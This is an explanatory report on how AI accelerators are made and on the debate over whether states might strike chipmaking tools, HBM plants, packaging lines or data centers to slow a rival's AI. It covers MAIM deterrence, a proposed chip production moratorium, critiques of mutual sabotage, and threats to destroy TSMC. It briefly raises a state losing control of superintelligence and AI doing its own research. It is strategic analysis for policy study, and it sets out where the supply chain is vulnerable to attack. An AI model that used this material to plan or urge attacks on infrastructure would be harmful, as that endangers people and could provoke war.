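# Chipmaking Tools, Advanced Packaging and High-Bandwidth Memory as Possible Targets in a Conflict over AI

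## How AI chips are made and why their supply chain enters a debate about military strikes

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors that do very large amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel, which makes up most of the work of training or running an AI model. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design the leading ones but do not manufacture them. All four companies depend on three industries, each with one to three companies supplying nearly the whole world: extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, whose scanners print the finest patterns on a chip; advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory closely enough to work as one chip; and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory beside the processor that feeds it data quickly.

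This concentration has drawn chipmaking into a debate about whether a state that wanted to slow a rival's AI program by force would gain more by attacking the data centers where AI runs or by disrupting the industries that make their chips. The debate concerns kinetic strikes, which use physical force, rather than cyberattacks or trade restrictions. It includes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal for states to deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any such bid.

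The question would become pressing if, for example, a rival stole a frontier model. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which the thief could copy almost effortlessly and the owner would have no sure way to get back. But serving the model to many users, or training a better one from it, takes tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which can't be copied like a file. An owner who saw no way to recover the weights might therefore target the hardware, either the accelerators the rival already has or those it expects to receive. Choosing between these targets requires some knowledge of how accelerators are made.

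### From silicon wafer to data center

An accelerator begins as two separate products, logic and memory, made by different companies. TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes most of the logic. It has roughly 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced processes, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research group's dataset on chip components. TSMC takes a design from a company such as Nvidia and prints it layer by layer onto a silicon disc 12 inches across. For each layer, a scanner projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch that pattern into the material beneath. EUV scanners print only the finest layers, just a handful even on a 3-nanometer chip, and older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the rest, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The finished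 disc, called a leading-edge logic wafer, yields dozens of accelerator dies.

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. They also use EUV for some layers, and in 2026 SK Hynix alone ordered about 30 EUV scanners, worth $7.9 billion. The memory makers thin some of their DRAM dies, stack them into HBM and ship the stacks to TSMC. TSMC sets logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a common base and wires them together, a form of advanced packaging it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The finished accelerator is installed in a data center server and becomes part of the installed compute, the AI chips already in use.

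The order of these steps is fixed because packaging cannot start until the HBM arrives. Epoch AI estimates that a logic wafer is finished about ten weeks before the accelerator ships. Testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and testing take around eight. A separate Epoch AI estimate, of AI's demands on the supply chain, places the fabrication of logic dies roughly 16 weeks before shipment. The two figures may mark different points in production, since the shorter one counts from a finished wafer. By either estimate, a few months' worth of unfinished accelerators is in production at any time.

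AI chip output grows only as fast as the slowest stage of production allows, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) points out, and the slowest stage has changed. Packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then added packaging capacity, and HBM became the tighter limit, probably until the end of 2027. Customers were reportedly so short of memory that they offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV scanners for them. In October 2026 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the scanners, said that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would also fall short of demand, and some customers had begun asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). The industry therefore has little idle capacity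 to cover a loss. Leading-edge logic is a partial exception, because AI chips used only about 12 percent of it in 2025, compared with over 90 percent of HBM and CoWoS packaging.

Huawei builds its Ascend accelerators through a largely separate manufacturing chain because US export controls cut it off from TSMC. That separation matters for any conflict between the United States and China. Ascend accelerators made up roughly 6 percent of the AI chips sold in 2025.

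### The EUV scanner

A scanner shines light at a mask that carries the circuit pattern and projects a reduced image of it onto the wafer. How fine that image can be follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the optics can collect and focus, and k₁ stands for the rest of the process, including the mask and the coating. The best DUV scanners use light of 193 nanometers and reach an NA of 1.35, which makes λ/NA about 143 nanometers. A standard EUV scanner has a lower NA, 0.33, but its light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometers, so the ratio drops to about 41 nanometers. With k₁ a little above 0.3, it can print 13-nanometer features in a single exposure. A chipmaker without EUV can approach such patterns by printing one layer in several passes, but this adds steps. Tom's Hardware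 reports that the 7-nanometer generation takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV, compared with nine with EUV.

EUV light is hard to make and harder to steer. Early researchers tried wavelengths from 4 to 40 nanometers before settling on 13.5, which ASML's *Making EUV* describes as the best wavelength for generating light from tin plasma. A generator fires droplets of molten tin at 70 meters per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a second, much stronger pulse vaporizes the disc into a plasma that emits EUV light. The machine does this 50,000 times a second, according to ASML.

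Almost every material, including glass and air, absorbs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so an EUV scanner guides the light with mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 layers designed to reflect as much light as possible. ZEISS, the German optics company that makes the mirrors, says each one can reflect at most about 70 percent of the light. After ten such reflections, less than 3 percent would remain (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). This loss is one reason the light source has to be so powerful.

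The surfaces must also be smooth to within less than the thickness of an atom. ASML says that if a mirror were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be one millimeter high, while ZEISS puts it at a tenth of a millimeter. A single mirror takes months to make. While the scanner runs, pulses of light warm its optics, and thousands of actuators shift the mirrors slightly to correct the distortion.

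ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, though Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had developed a prototype of its own. TRUMPF, a German laser maker, describes EUV as the joint work of ASML, Zeiss and itself. ASML shipped only 48 EUV machines in 2025. A current standard model costs roughly $180 million, and the newest type, which has a higher numerical aperture, costs about $380 million. Intel, one of the first buyers of the newest type, says that each machine arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble.

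### High-bandwidth memory

A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. When a language model writes an answer, the accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token (a word or piece of a word), along with a growing record of the conversation so far. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that memory speed limits most of this work before arithmetic speed does. HBM eases the limit by using many connections to the processor at once, each of them unremarkable. A stack of the HBM3E generation has over 1,000, and a stack of its successor, HBM4, has 2,048 data connections and moves about two terabytes a second.

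High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has to sit right against the processor, where there is little room, so manufacturers stack the DRAM dies vertically. Each die is 30 to 50 micrometers thick, according to the market research firm TrendForce. A base die at the bottom handles communication with the processor. Power and data travel up and down the stack through copper-filled holes in the silicon called through-silicon vias. An HBM4 stack has more than 20,000 of them, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of a company talk at a chip-design conference. At the time, SK Hynix had stacks of 12 DRAM dies in production and stacks of 16 in qualification. The whole stack can be at most 775 micrometers high, the thickness of an ordinary silicon wafer.

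To fit more dies into a stack of the same height, manufacturers must grind each die thinner, and thin dies warp and break. More layers also mean more bonds that can fail. In a simplified calculation by Patel and colleagues, if each bond between layers succeeds 99 percent of the time, a stack with eight bonds is sound 92 percent of the time (0.99⁸). By the same formula, a stack with 16 bonds is sound 85 percent of the time. Real yields fall faster because small flaws that are harmless in one layer can cause harm in combination. SK Hynix tests each finished stack before packaging so that defective ones don't take up expensive space on the interposer.

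An ordinary DRAM line can switch to HBM, but the maker must add tools for etching and filling the vias, grinding the wafers and bonding the dies. Each wafer also yields less memory because the vias take up room. SK Hynix's DDR4, a standard type of DRAM, holds 85 percent more data per square millimeter than its HBM3. Switching a wafer to HBM therefore reduces the memory supply for phones and computers by more than it increases the supply for AI.

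SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to rounded Counterpoint Research figures reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). SK Hynix maintains that rivals cannot reproduce its lead quickly, but recent history casts some doubt on that claim. Samsung's share was 21 percent one quarter earlier, and Micron became a serious supplier without ever having sold standard HBM3. Both were already large DRAM makers, however, so their progress is weak evidence of how a newcomer would fare.

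### CoWoS and the interposer

Each memory stack needs a thousand or more wires, and each chip has several stacks. That is far more wiring than a circuit board can fit in the space available. CoWoS instead places the processor and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring that is made of silicon in the classic version. Signals between the dies travel only a short way through it. The interposer sits on a substrate, a larger base that connects the package to the rest of the server.

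Size is one source of difficulty. A scanner can expose only a limited area at a time, which chipmakers call one reticle and TSMC's annual report for 2024 puts at about 830 square millimeters. Large accelerators need interposers several times as big. TSMC's *CoWoS®* gives a limit of 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimeters, for the silicon version. For larger interposers, the company recommends other designs. One of them, CoWoS-L, entered volume production in 2024. It replaces the single sheet of silicon with a molded layer that has small silicon bridges only where the wiring must be densest.

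Heat also makes packaging difficult. Silicon and the materials beneath it expand at different rates as they warm, which strains the many tiny joints between them. A mistake at this stage is expensive because it can ruin the logic dies and HBM stacks already in the package. HBM alone had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip by the end of 2025.

However, the wiring is coarse by chipmaking standards. In the variant that uses polymer and copper instead of silicon, the lines are two micrometers wide, around 150 times the finest feature a standard EUV scanner can print. TSMC has also produced CoWoS in volume since 2012, though demand took off only with the generative AI boom that began in late 2022. The coarse wiring and TSMC's long experience help explain how quickly the company has expanded capacity. Industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put it at 13,000 to 16,000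 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later.

### Stocks, flows and toolmakers

An attack on data centers would hit computing capacity already installed, while an attack on chipmaking would hit the supply of new AI chips. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. The computing capacity added each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024.

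If additions double every nine months, the last nine months added as much compute as all the time before, and the next nine months will add as much as the whole existing stock. The table shows a country's installed compute under that assumption, with its level on the day of the loss set at 1. In one case, the country loses all its AI chips but still receives its usual share of new ones. In the other, it keeps all its chips but receives no more.

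| Months after the loss | No loss | Installed compute lost | Supply of new chips lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Losing the data centers hurts more for the first nine months. After that, losing new chips hurts more, and the gap widens for as long as production stays down. This calculation extends a trend and is not a forecast. It assumes that a country without data centers could house and power its new chips at once, and it ignores the half-made accelerators that would still be finished after a stoppage. It also ignores that old chips fail and become outdated. Epoch AI found that the median leading chip trained its last frontier model 3.9 years after its release. Even with considerable adjustments for these factors, there would still be a crossover. The outcome depends on replacement time, which is the time from losing production capacity to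 having equivalent capacity working again. If chipmaking recovered within a few months, the figures in the last column would not fall far behind.

The same distinction applies one step further up the supply chain. The scanners at work in chip factories are also a stock, and ASML's yearly output is the flow that adds to it. When a chip factory goes out of action, its output of wafers stops at once, but toolmakers can still equip another. If a toolmaker were lost instead, TSMC's existing scanners would at first print as many wafers as before, and AI developers might notice nothing for some time. The effects would come later, as new factories waited for machines and old ones ran short of parts and service. The need for service is substantial, and ASML took in €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrading its machines in 2025. Until the toolmaker was rebuilt, factories that depended on it could not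 expand in the usual way or fully replace lost capacity.

There are three main views on what this implies for military strikes. One is that a strike would achieve the most by cutting off a rival's future chips, another is that it would achieve the most by hitting the data centers the rival already has, and the third is that these industries are worth more intact than destroyed. These views differ on four questions about each industry: what fraction of its output goes into AI chips (its AI share), how long it would take to replace (its replacement time), how soon its loss would begin to slow AI development, and which third countries a strike on it would draw into the conflict.

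## Two views of what a strike would aim at: future chips or existing data centers

The fullest argument for cutting off future chips comes from researchers who want governments to agree to halt production and mention acting alone only as a fallback. The argument for targeting existing data centers comes from a theory of deterrence, whose supporters hope the threat of an attack will make one unnecessary. Both groups fear superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task, but they expect governments to act at different times, which explains much of their disagreement over targets.

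### The case for stopping new chips

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines a Chip Production Moratorium, which would pause the production of new AI compute worldwide but let chips already in data centers keep running. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would plausibly cause human extinction. Barnett and colleagues think the pause alone might delay dangerous AI by decades, though controls on installed compute and limits on research into better algorithms would help.

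The plan assumes that the world may not yet have built the hardware that dangerous AI would need. Writing in mid-2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If the hundredfold figure is right, 99 percent of the compute available in 2030 had not been built when they wrote. Recent growth makes that plausible, since a stock that doubles every nine months grows about a hundredfold in five years. The tenfold figure implies somewhat faster growth, doubling about every seven months. If compute doubles every nine months, each year of delay means freezing the world's compute at a level two and a half times higher. Barnett and colleagues accept that the plan's effectiveness depends on how soon governments adopt it.

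They consider a halt feasible because chip plants are expensive, large and fragile, and only dozens are highly advanced. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, extend the argument to the other bottlenecks. Their main proposal is to track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center. If tracking failed, they argue, governments could stop production altogether, because so few plants and suppliers exist at each stage. They also think nobody could now build a secret plant for frontier AI chips, because it would have to be so large and complex. But they assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which would be among the largest for a state considering force against plants on another country's territory.

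A production halt is also easy for others to see. To enforce a limit on how developers use their chips, inspectors have to find out what the chips are computing, and from the outside a data center training a forbidden model may look much like one answering customers' questions. To verify a production halt, they only have to find out whether a plant is making cutting-edge chips. Barnett and colleagues say rival states could easily check this independently, and they mention satellite images and electricity use as evidence. They rate the technology for verifying a plant's closure as ready now. They give their lowest rating, for technology without even a working prototype, to monitoring chip use through software or special hardware in the chips. They also rate cruder controls on a whole data center, such as limits on the connections between chips, as ready. A production halt therefore has the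 clearest advantage over agreements that would permit some uses of a chip and forbid others.

Detecting a violation does not guarantee a response in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that secretly resumes work. The leader loses ground until it has both detected the breach and carried out its response, or until the agreed pause runs out. By then the follower may be better off than if it had complied, even though the monitoring worked. Other states would probably have longer to respond to a breach of a production halt than to a breach of a limit on training, unless the violator had hidden a stock of finished parts. A chip plant that secretly restarted would ship no accelerators for months, since packaging, assembly and testing alone take about two, whereas a developer that broke a training limit would start to gain on the first day.

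None of this is a plan for attack. Barnett and colleagues write that the moratorium "may even be implemented unilaterally" as a last resort, and that the possibility of this alone might encourage rivals to coordinate. Their outline does not explain what acting alone would involve. A government might close its own plants, refuse to sell equipment abroad or attack plants elsewhere, and only the last requires force.

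Their other work shows that they would much prefer an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and limit the size of training runs. The coalition would pressure states outside it with measures such as sanctions, and would disrupt a superintelligence project if necessary. They think restraint by one country would achieve little, because the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months if the US paused. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as low under an agreed halt and high in a world where states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Even among people who favor agreements, only a minority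 want to stop chip production. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production and two would cap it.

Supporters of the moratorium want production to be able to resume once AI is safe, which is possible if plants are closed but not if a strike destroys them. They also want the pause to bind everyone, whereas an attacker might well keep building. The points about growth and concentration still hold if one state uses force against another's suppliers. A delay of decades is much harder to hope for, because the victim would have strong reasons to rebuild and no agreement forbidding it.

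### The case for striking data centers

The idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals and possibly their nuclear deterrents. That state might also lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

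The idea of attacking a data center to stop dangerous AI is older than MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a MIRI essay by David Abecassis, one of the three researchers behind the moratorium, traces it to a 2023 *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky wanted an international ban on frontier AI development, with signatories willing to bomb a data center that violated it. MAIM in its simplest form relies on each state's fear of being dominated, so it doesn't need a ban or a treaty.

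The main trigger that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang name is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation develops the next. A developer that reached this point could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Hendrycks and Khoja say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which is enough time for a rival to intervene.

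Intervention would follow an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and kinetic strikes to wider hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. Physical attacks would target data centers or the power plants that supply them. Chip plants appear only as a possible target of covert sabotage, and no step involves a state destroying them by force. Escalating gradually gives the other side chances to back down. MIRI points out that it also suits an attacker who has to try milder measures to find out whether they will work.

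Given this trigger, data centers are the natural target, because a recursion would run on installed compute. If it took six months, a state that cut off its rival's chip supply on the first day would leave the project with all the accelerators it already had, and the project would still receive those already in packaging. Destroying the data centers would interrupt the work at once. At recent growth rates, it takes about nine months for the loss of new chips to do more damage than the loss of installed ones, and the contest might be over by then.

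Hendrycks and Khoja also think that data centers are hard to protect. Frontier AI development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers could not easily put them underground. A developer that spent time and effort on protecting them would fall behind competitors that did not. MAIM's supporters advise states against hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival could read as a drastic escalation, because deterrence depends on each side remaining vulnerable.

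Aiming at data centers is also meant to stop one project while limiting the damage to the rest of the rival's economy and the risk of war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They also want states to develop ways of distinguishing destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, so that an attacker could spare data centers that only run everyday AI services. They prefer means short of force and expect that kinetic strikes would probably be unnecessary.

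An attack on chip production could hardly single out one AI project, because the same HBM and packaging lines supply the project a rival fears, chatbots that no one considers a threat, and quite possibly the attacker's own data centers. Many of these plants are also in third countries, so a strike on them would bring another state into the conflict from the start.

MAIM's supporters do, however, think the chip industry is vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could delay production of top AI hardware for months or even years, because so much can go wrong in making it. They cite this, along with the size of data centers and the weak security of AI companies, as a sign that rivals could sabotage frontier AI, but they do not say when a state should prefer to attack chip production. They agree with the moratorium's supporters that the industry is concentrated and fragile,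 but disagree about how early a government would have cause to act.

### Doubts about mutual sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks the conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear launch is a distinct event that the other side can see coming and trace to a country, and a retaliatory strike is very likely to succeed. AI development, by contrast, moves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, and a rival may be unable to tell how capable a new model is. Governments also regard training AI as normal business and firing missiles at data centers as unacceptable, so MAIM would hold only if they came to see large training runs as acts of war.

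Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is mistaken because MAIM depends on preemption rather than retaliation. They liken MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A state would sabotage a project it saw as an imminent threat, without waiting for the rival to attack, and the risk of sabotage could deter a developer even if nobody could later prove who was responsible. They also deny that deterrence needs exact limits. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test the limit.

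This is a fair answer on attribution and a reasonable one on red lines. It does less to show that an attack would work, which matters at least as much for preemption as for retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could rebuild its data centers, move training to other sites or divide it among many of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI that suggest how hard the chips would be to find. Working from public sources and looking only for large facilities, Epoch AI had identified the data centers that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could tell which company owned 78 percent of the chips, but not necessarily where they were. Intelligence agencies presumably know a good deal more, but they would still have to find most of a rival's chips. At recent growth rates, a country that kept a third of its chips would be back to its old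 level in little more than a year.

MIRI's essay is skeptical for similar reasons. It cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet is often held up as a model of successful sabotage, but it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the exercises Abecassis had seen, in which players act out a race between the United States and China, both sides sabotaged each other and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Such games are weak evidence, and Abecassis acknowledges how few there were. Even without them, the prospect of a delay may not be enough to make a government give up if the prize is lasting dominance.

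Supporters of MAIM can accept much of this. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, since that state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until governments can build a more stable arrangement based on inspection and verification. A defender of the proposal, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggests that a rival could threaten to sabotage a large underground data center during construction. That would make the threat more effective, because the rival would act before the project was safe from attack, but the attack would also come before the owner had trained anything dangerous.

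A strike could also lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data center would probably provoke a stronger reaction. Chinese leaders might then prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, and if American leaders expected this, the threat of a strike would not deter them. Barnett and Scher add that most past sabotage of rival technology took place in wartime, and that destroying data centers would be a dramatic break with current relations between the two countries.

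In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney tries to quantify these doubts. The estimate assumes that the United States leads and China considers sabotage, though the roles could be reversed. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would take action that set American AI back by at least six months. If China took such action, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would give way rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives MAIM about a 25 percent chance of slowing AI substantially. Delaney reaches this figure despite having co-written the best-known critique of MAIM. It is one analyst's judgment, though, and the three probabilities are not fully independent, since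 China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to fight back.

### Threats against production before a project is visible

The most direct objection to stopping production is that the chips already in use may be enough. Barnett and Scher themselves raised this possibility two months before the moratorium paper. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues makes it concrete. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a common level of precision. If 10,000 of them ran at half that speed, they would need little more than two days:

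10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵) = 200,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 days

A data center of that size is about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and it would hold roughly one in 2,000 of the world's chips. If danger begins where the treaty estimates it might, a halt in production would leave in place thousands of times more hardware than a forbidden training run requires. Scher and colleagues recognize this problem, since their treaty would also require anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to keep them in a monitored facility. They set the limit on training runs cautiously because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take. Halting production makes sense on its own only if the true amount is far above that limit, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for any given ability.

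A second difficulty is timing. Because losing new chips takes months to have an effect, a state would have to attack production well before a rival began a recursion, when there was no dangerous project to point to. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in an online magazine, gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. An attack based on that mistake could start a needless war. A government that judged its rival by the number of chips it received could also make the opposite error and miss real progress. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised US officials with a strong model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American counterparts.

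MIRI's essay argues for drawing the red line early, at advanced chip fabrication or at large concentrations of compute. Abecassis considers an intelligence recursion about the worst red line. A rival might not detect one until it had almost no time left to respond, and because AI takes over research gradually, a recursion may have no clear starting point. A model's abilities are hard to predict even for the people training it and can grow after training ends, and a foreign government would have to judge them from a distance. Chip plants and large data centers are much easier to observe. Abecassis acknowledges that preventing advanced AI this early would also delay some of its benefits.

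Moving the red line back to chip production makes violations easier to see but doesn't make the threat more credible. A state with long-range weapons might well be able to damage a rival's chip supply, but the rival would still question whether it would start a war over factories that mostly serve legal and ordinary purposes. Under MAIM, a government can avoid attack by giving up one especially dangerous kind of research. To avoid an attack on production, it would have to give up much of its AI industry, and it might prefer to risk the attack. Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, no state already makes threats or commits sabotage to stop AI progress, and leaves the answer to future research. The simplest explanation is that few governments yet fear superintelligence enough to fight over it. If so, a threat against chip plants would fail today, however vulnerable the plants were.

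Attacks on AI infrastructure could come to seem less outlandish. Hendrycks and Khoja note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect norms to shift as governments understand what is at stake. War would change the calculation faster. Delaney says such attacks would seem less extreme if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. In that case, neither side would need to wait for evidence of a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI, and a long war would allow time for the loss of new chips to matter.

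Limits on production could also strengthen a threat to attack data centers. Barnett and Scher argue that mutual sabotage can be stable only if states can detect and stop a dangerous project within the rival's "breakout time", the time it needs to complete the project in secret. Countries could lengthen breakout time by agreeing to dismantle data centers and chip plants, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. With fewer chips in existence and in production, an attack on the remaining data centers would be more likely to stop a project and less urgent to launch. This works only if both sides agree to the cuts, because a side that imposed them by force would start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

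If a rival stole a frontier model, the owner would have a specific grievance and would not need to guess how capable the rival's AI was, so a threat would be easier to justify than one based on chip deliveries alone. But the thief could use the model immediately on accelerators it already had, and cutting off its future chips would not hinder that use in the first months.

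## The view that these bottlenecks are worth more intact

A government that can block sales of EUV scanners or HBM to a rival can get much of the benefit of destroying the plants that make them. The rival receives fewer AI chips, other customers keep receiving theirs, and the government can later lift the restriction in exchange for a concession. On this view, the bottlenecks are a source of leverage that a strike would destroy.

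Only some states hold that leverage. The United States and its partners control all three industries, so they would gain little by attacking plants that they need for their own AI and can stop from selling to China. China can't withhold scanners, packaging or HBM from anyone, though it does restrict exports of rare earth minerals. TSMC's survival matters to Chinese AI only to the extent that China still benefits from it. Anyone who holds this view therefore has to explain both what would restrain China from using force and what other countries can achieve without it.

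### The silicon testudo

Analysts often describe Taiwan's chip industry as a "silicon shield", because both China and the United States would lose so much if TSMC's factories stopped. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) think this explanation misses that the factories would be useless to a conqueror without foreign inputs. If TSMC could make leading-edge chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a reason to invade, since it could capture the factories and run them itself.

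TSMC can't make advanced chips on its own. Its most advanced lines need ASML's scanners, which need German lasers and mirrors. Chip designers rely on software mostly from American companies, and specialty chemicals come from Japan. An invader of Taiwan would capture none of these suppliers, and any one of them could halt production by withdrawing. Pham and Scholten call the arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

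Pham and Scholten contrast chips with oil. Whoever conquers an oil field can pump the oil, which is why Japan seized fields in Southeast Asia during the Second World War. A large volume of trade does not prevent war. Russia traded heavily with Europe before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and afterwards it found other buyers for its energy. They conclude that trade restrains an aggressor when it runs through a bottleneck that the aggressor can neither capture nor replace.

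The evidence comes from their academic study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), which examines which international crises escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method that records the conditions present in each case and looks for combinations that tend to accompany an outcome. Pham and Scholten wanted to know whether trade within complex production chains goes with less escalation than ordinary trade does, and they find that such chains are pacifying on the whole. That finding is about crises in general. The study treats chips separately, as a single case that illustrates how the mechanism might work between Taipei, Beijing and Washington, and the outcome of that case is not yet known.

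The theory also concerns conquest. A state that only wanted to slow a rival's AI would not need to run the factories it attacked. It would want them idle, the same outcome that would make an invasion pointless. Its own losses might still deter it, but their size would depend on how much it gets from the same suppliers.

### Whether to threaten TSMC's destruction

Some American strategists have proposed making the threat of idle factories explicit. In *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris (2021) judge that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. They argue that a threat to defeat the invasion is therefore losing credibility, and that a threat of general war is too dangerous to rely on. They suggest that Taiwan and the United States instead make the island not worth having, chiefly by planning to destroy TSMC's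 plants if China invades.

McKinney and Harris argued that the loss would hurt China badly, since Chinese plants made only 6 percent of the chips the country used in 2020. They expected its high-tech industries to stall during the war and the economic damage to last for years afterward. They also proposed sanctions and a plan to evacuate Taiwan's chip engineers. They wanted Washington to reassure Beijing that it doesn't support formal independence for Taiwan, so that China would have less to gain from war.

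The main difficulty with McKinney and Harris's plan is that China might not believe Taiwan would destroy its own most valuable industry. They suggest that Taiwan commit to the destruction in advance, so that an invasion would trigger it automatically. As a precedent, they cite Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its iron mines, a key source of ore for war industries, if Germany attacked. They concede that the plan would be very costly, that it means accepting the likely loss of Taiwan, and that no single punishment would be enough to deter China.

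The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, replied in *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* that China wanted Taiwan long before chips mattered and would want it just as much if the island were poor. A Chinese government that chose war would already have accepted the economic cost. Talk of demolition also helps Chinese propaganda. In March 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, accused the United States of secretly planning Taiwan's destruction. Above all, CFR considers the threat needless because the plants cannot run for long without American and allied equipment and support. If China took the plants, Washington could forbid US companies to supply or support them.

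Another critique, The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, argues that destroying TSMC would weaken Taiwan's defense during the war because the island's own missiles need advanced chips. It too favors an embargo.

Disabling the chipmaking machines remotely may be an even quicker way to deny China the plants. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC have ways to do this to the most advanced machines if China invades Taiwan. The South China Morning Post ran the story as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. If the report is right, it supports CFR's view that nobody needs to blow up the plants. For AI developers elsewhere, though, disabling the plants would have much the same effect as destroying them while the war lasts, because either would stop the supply of accelerators to everyone.

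CFR's point about motive also counts against the silicon testudo. If Chinese leaders would accept any economic loss to gain Taiwan, the prospect of idle factories would deter them no more than the prospect of destroyed ones. McKinney and Harris reply that Chinese leaders weigh Taiwan against other core interests, such as growth and domestic stability, and have tolerated the present situation for decades. China's restraint so far is consistent with both views, since China may have had military reasons to wait.

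The threat in *Broken Nest* is much weaker for AI than it was in 2021, when TSMC was China's most important chip supplier. US rules now bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, so losing TSMC would set back American AI far more than Chinese AI.

### What export controls have done to China's AI chips

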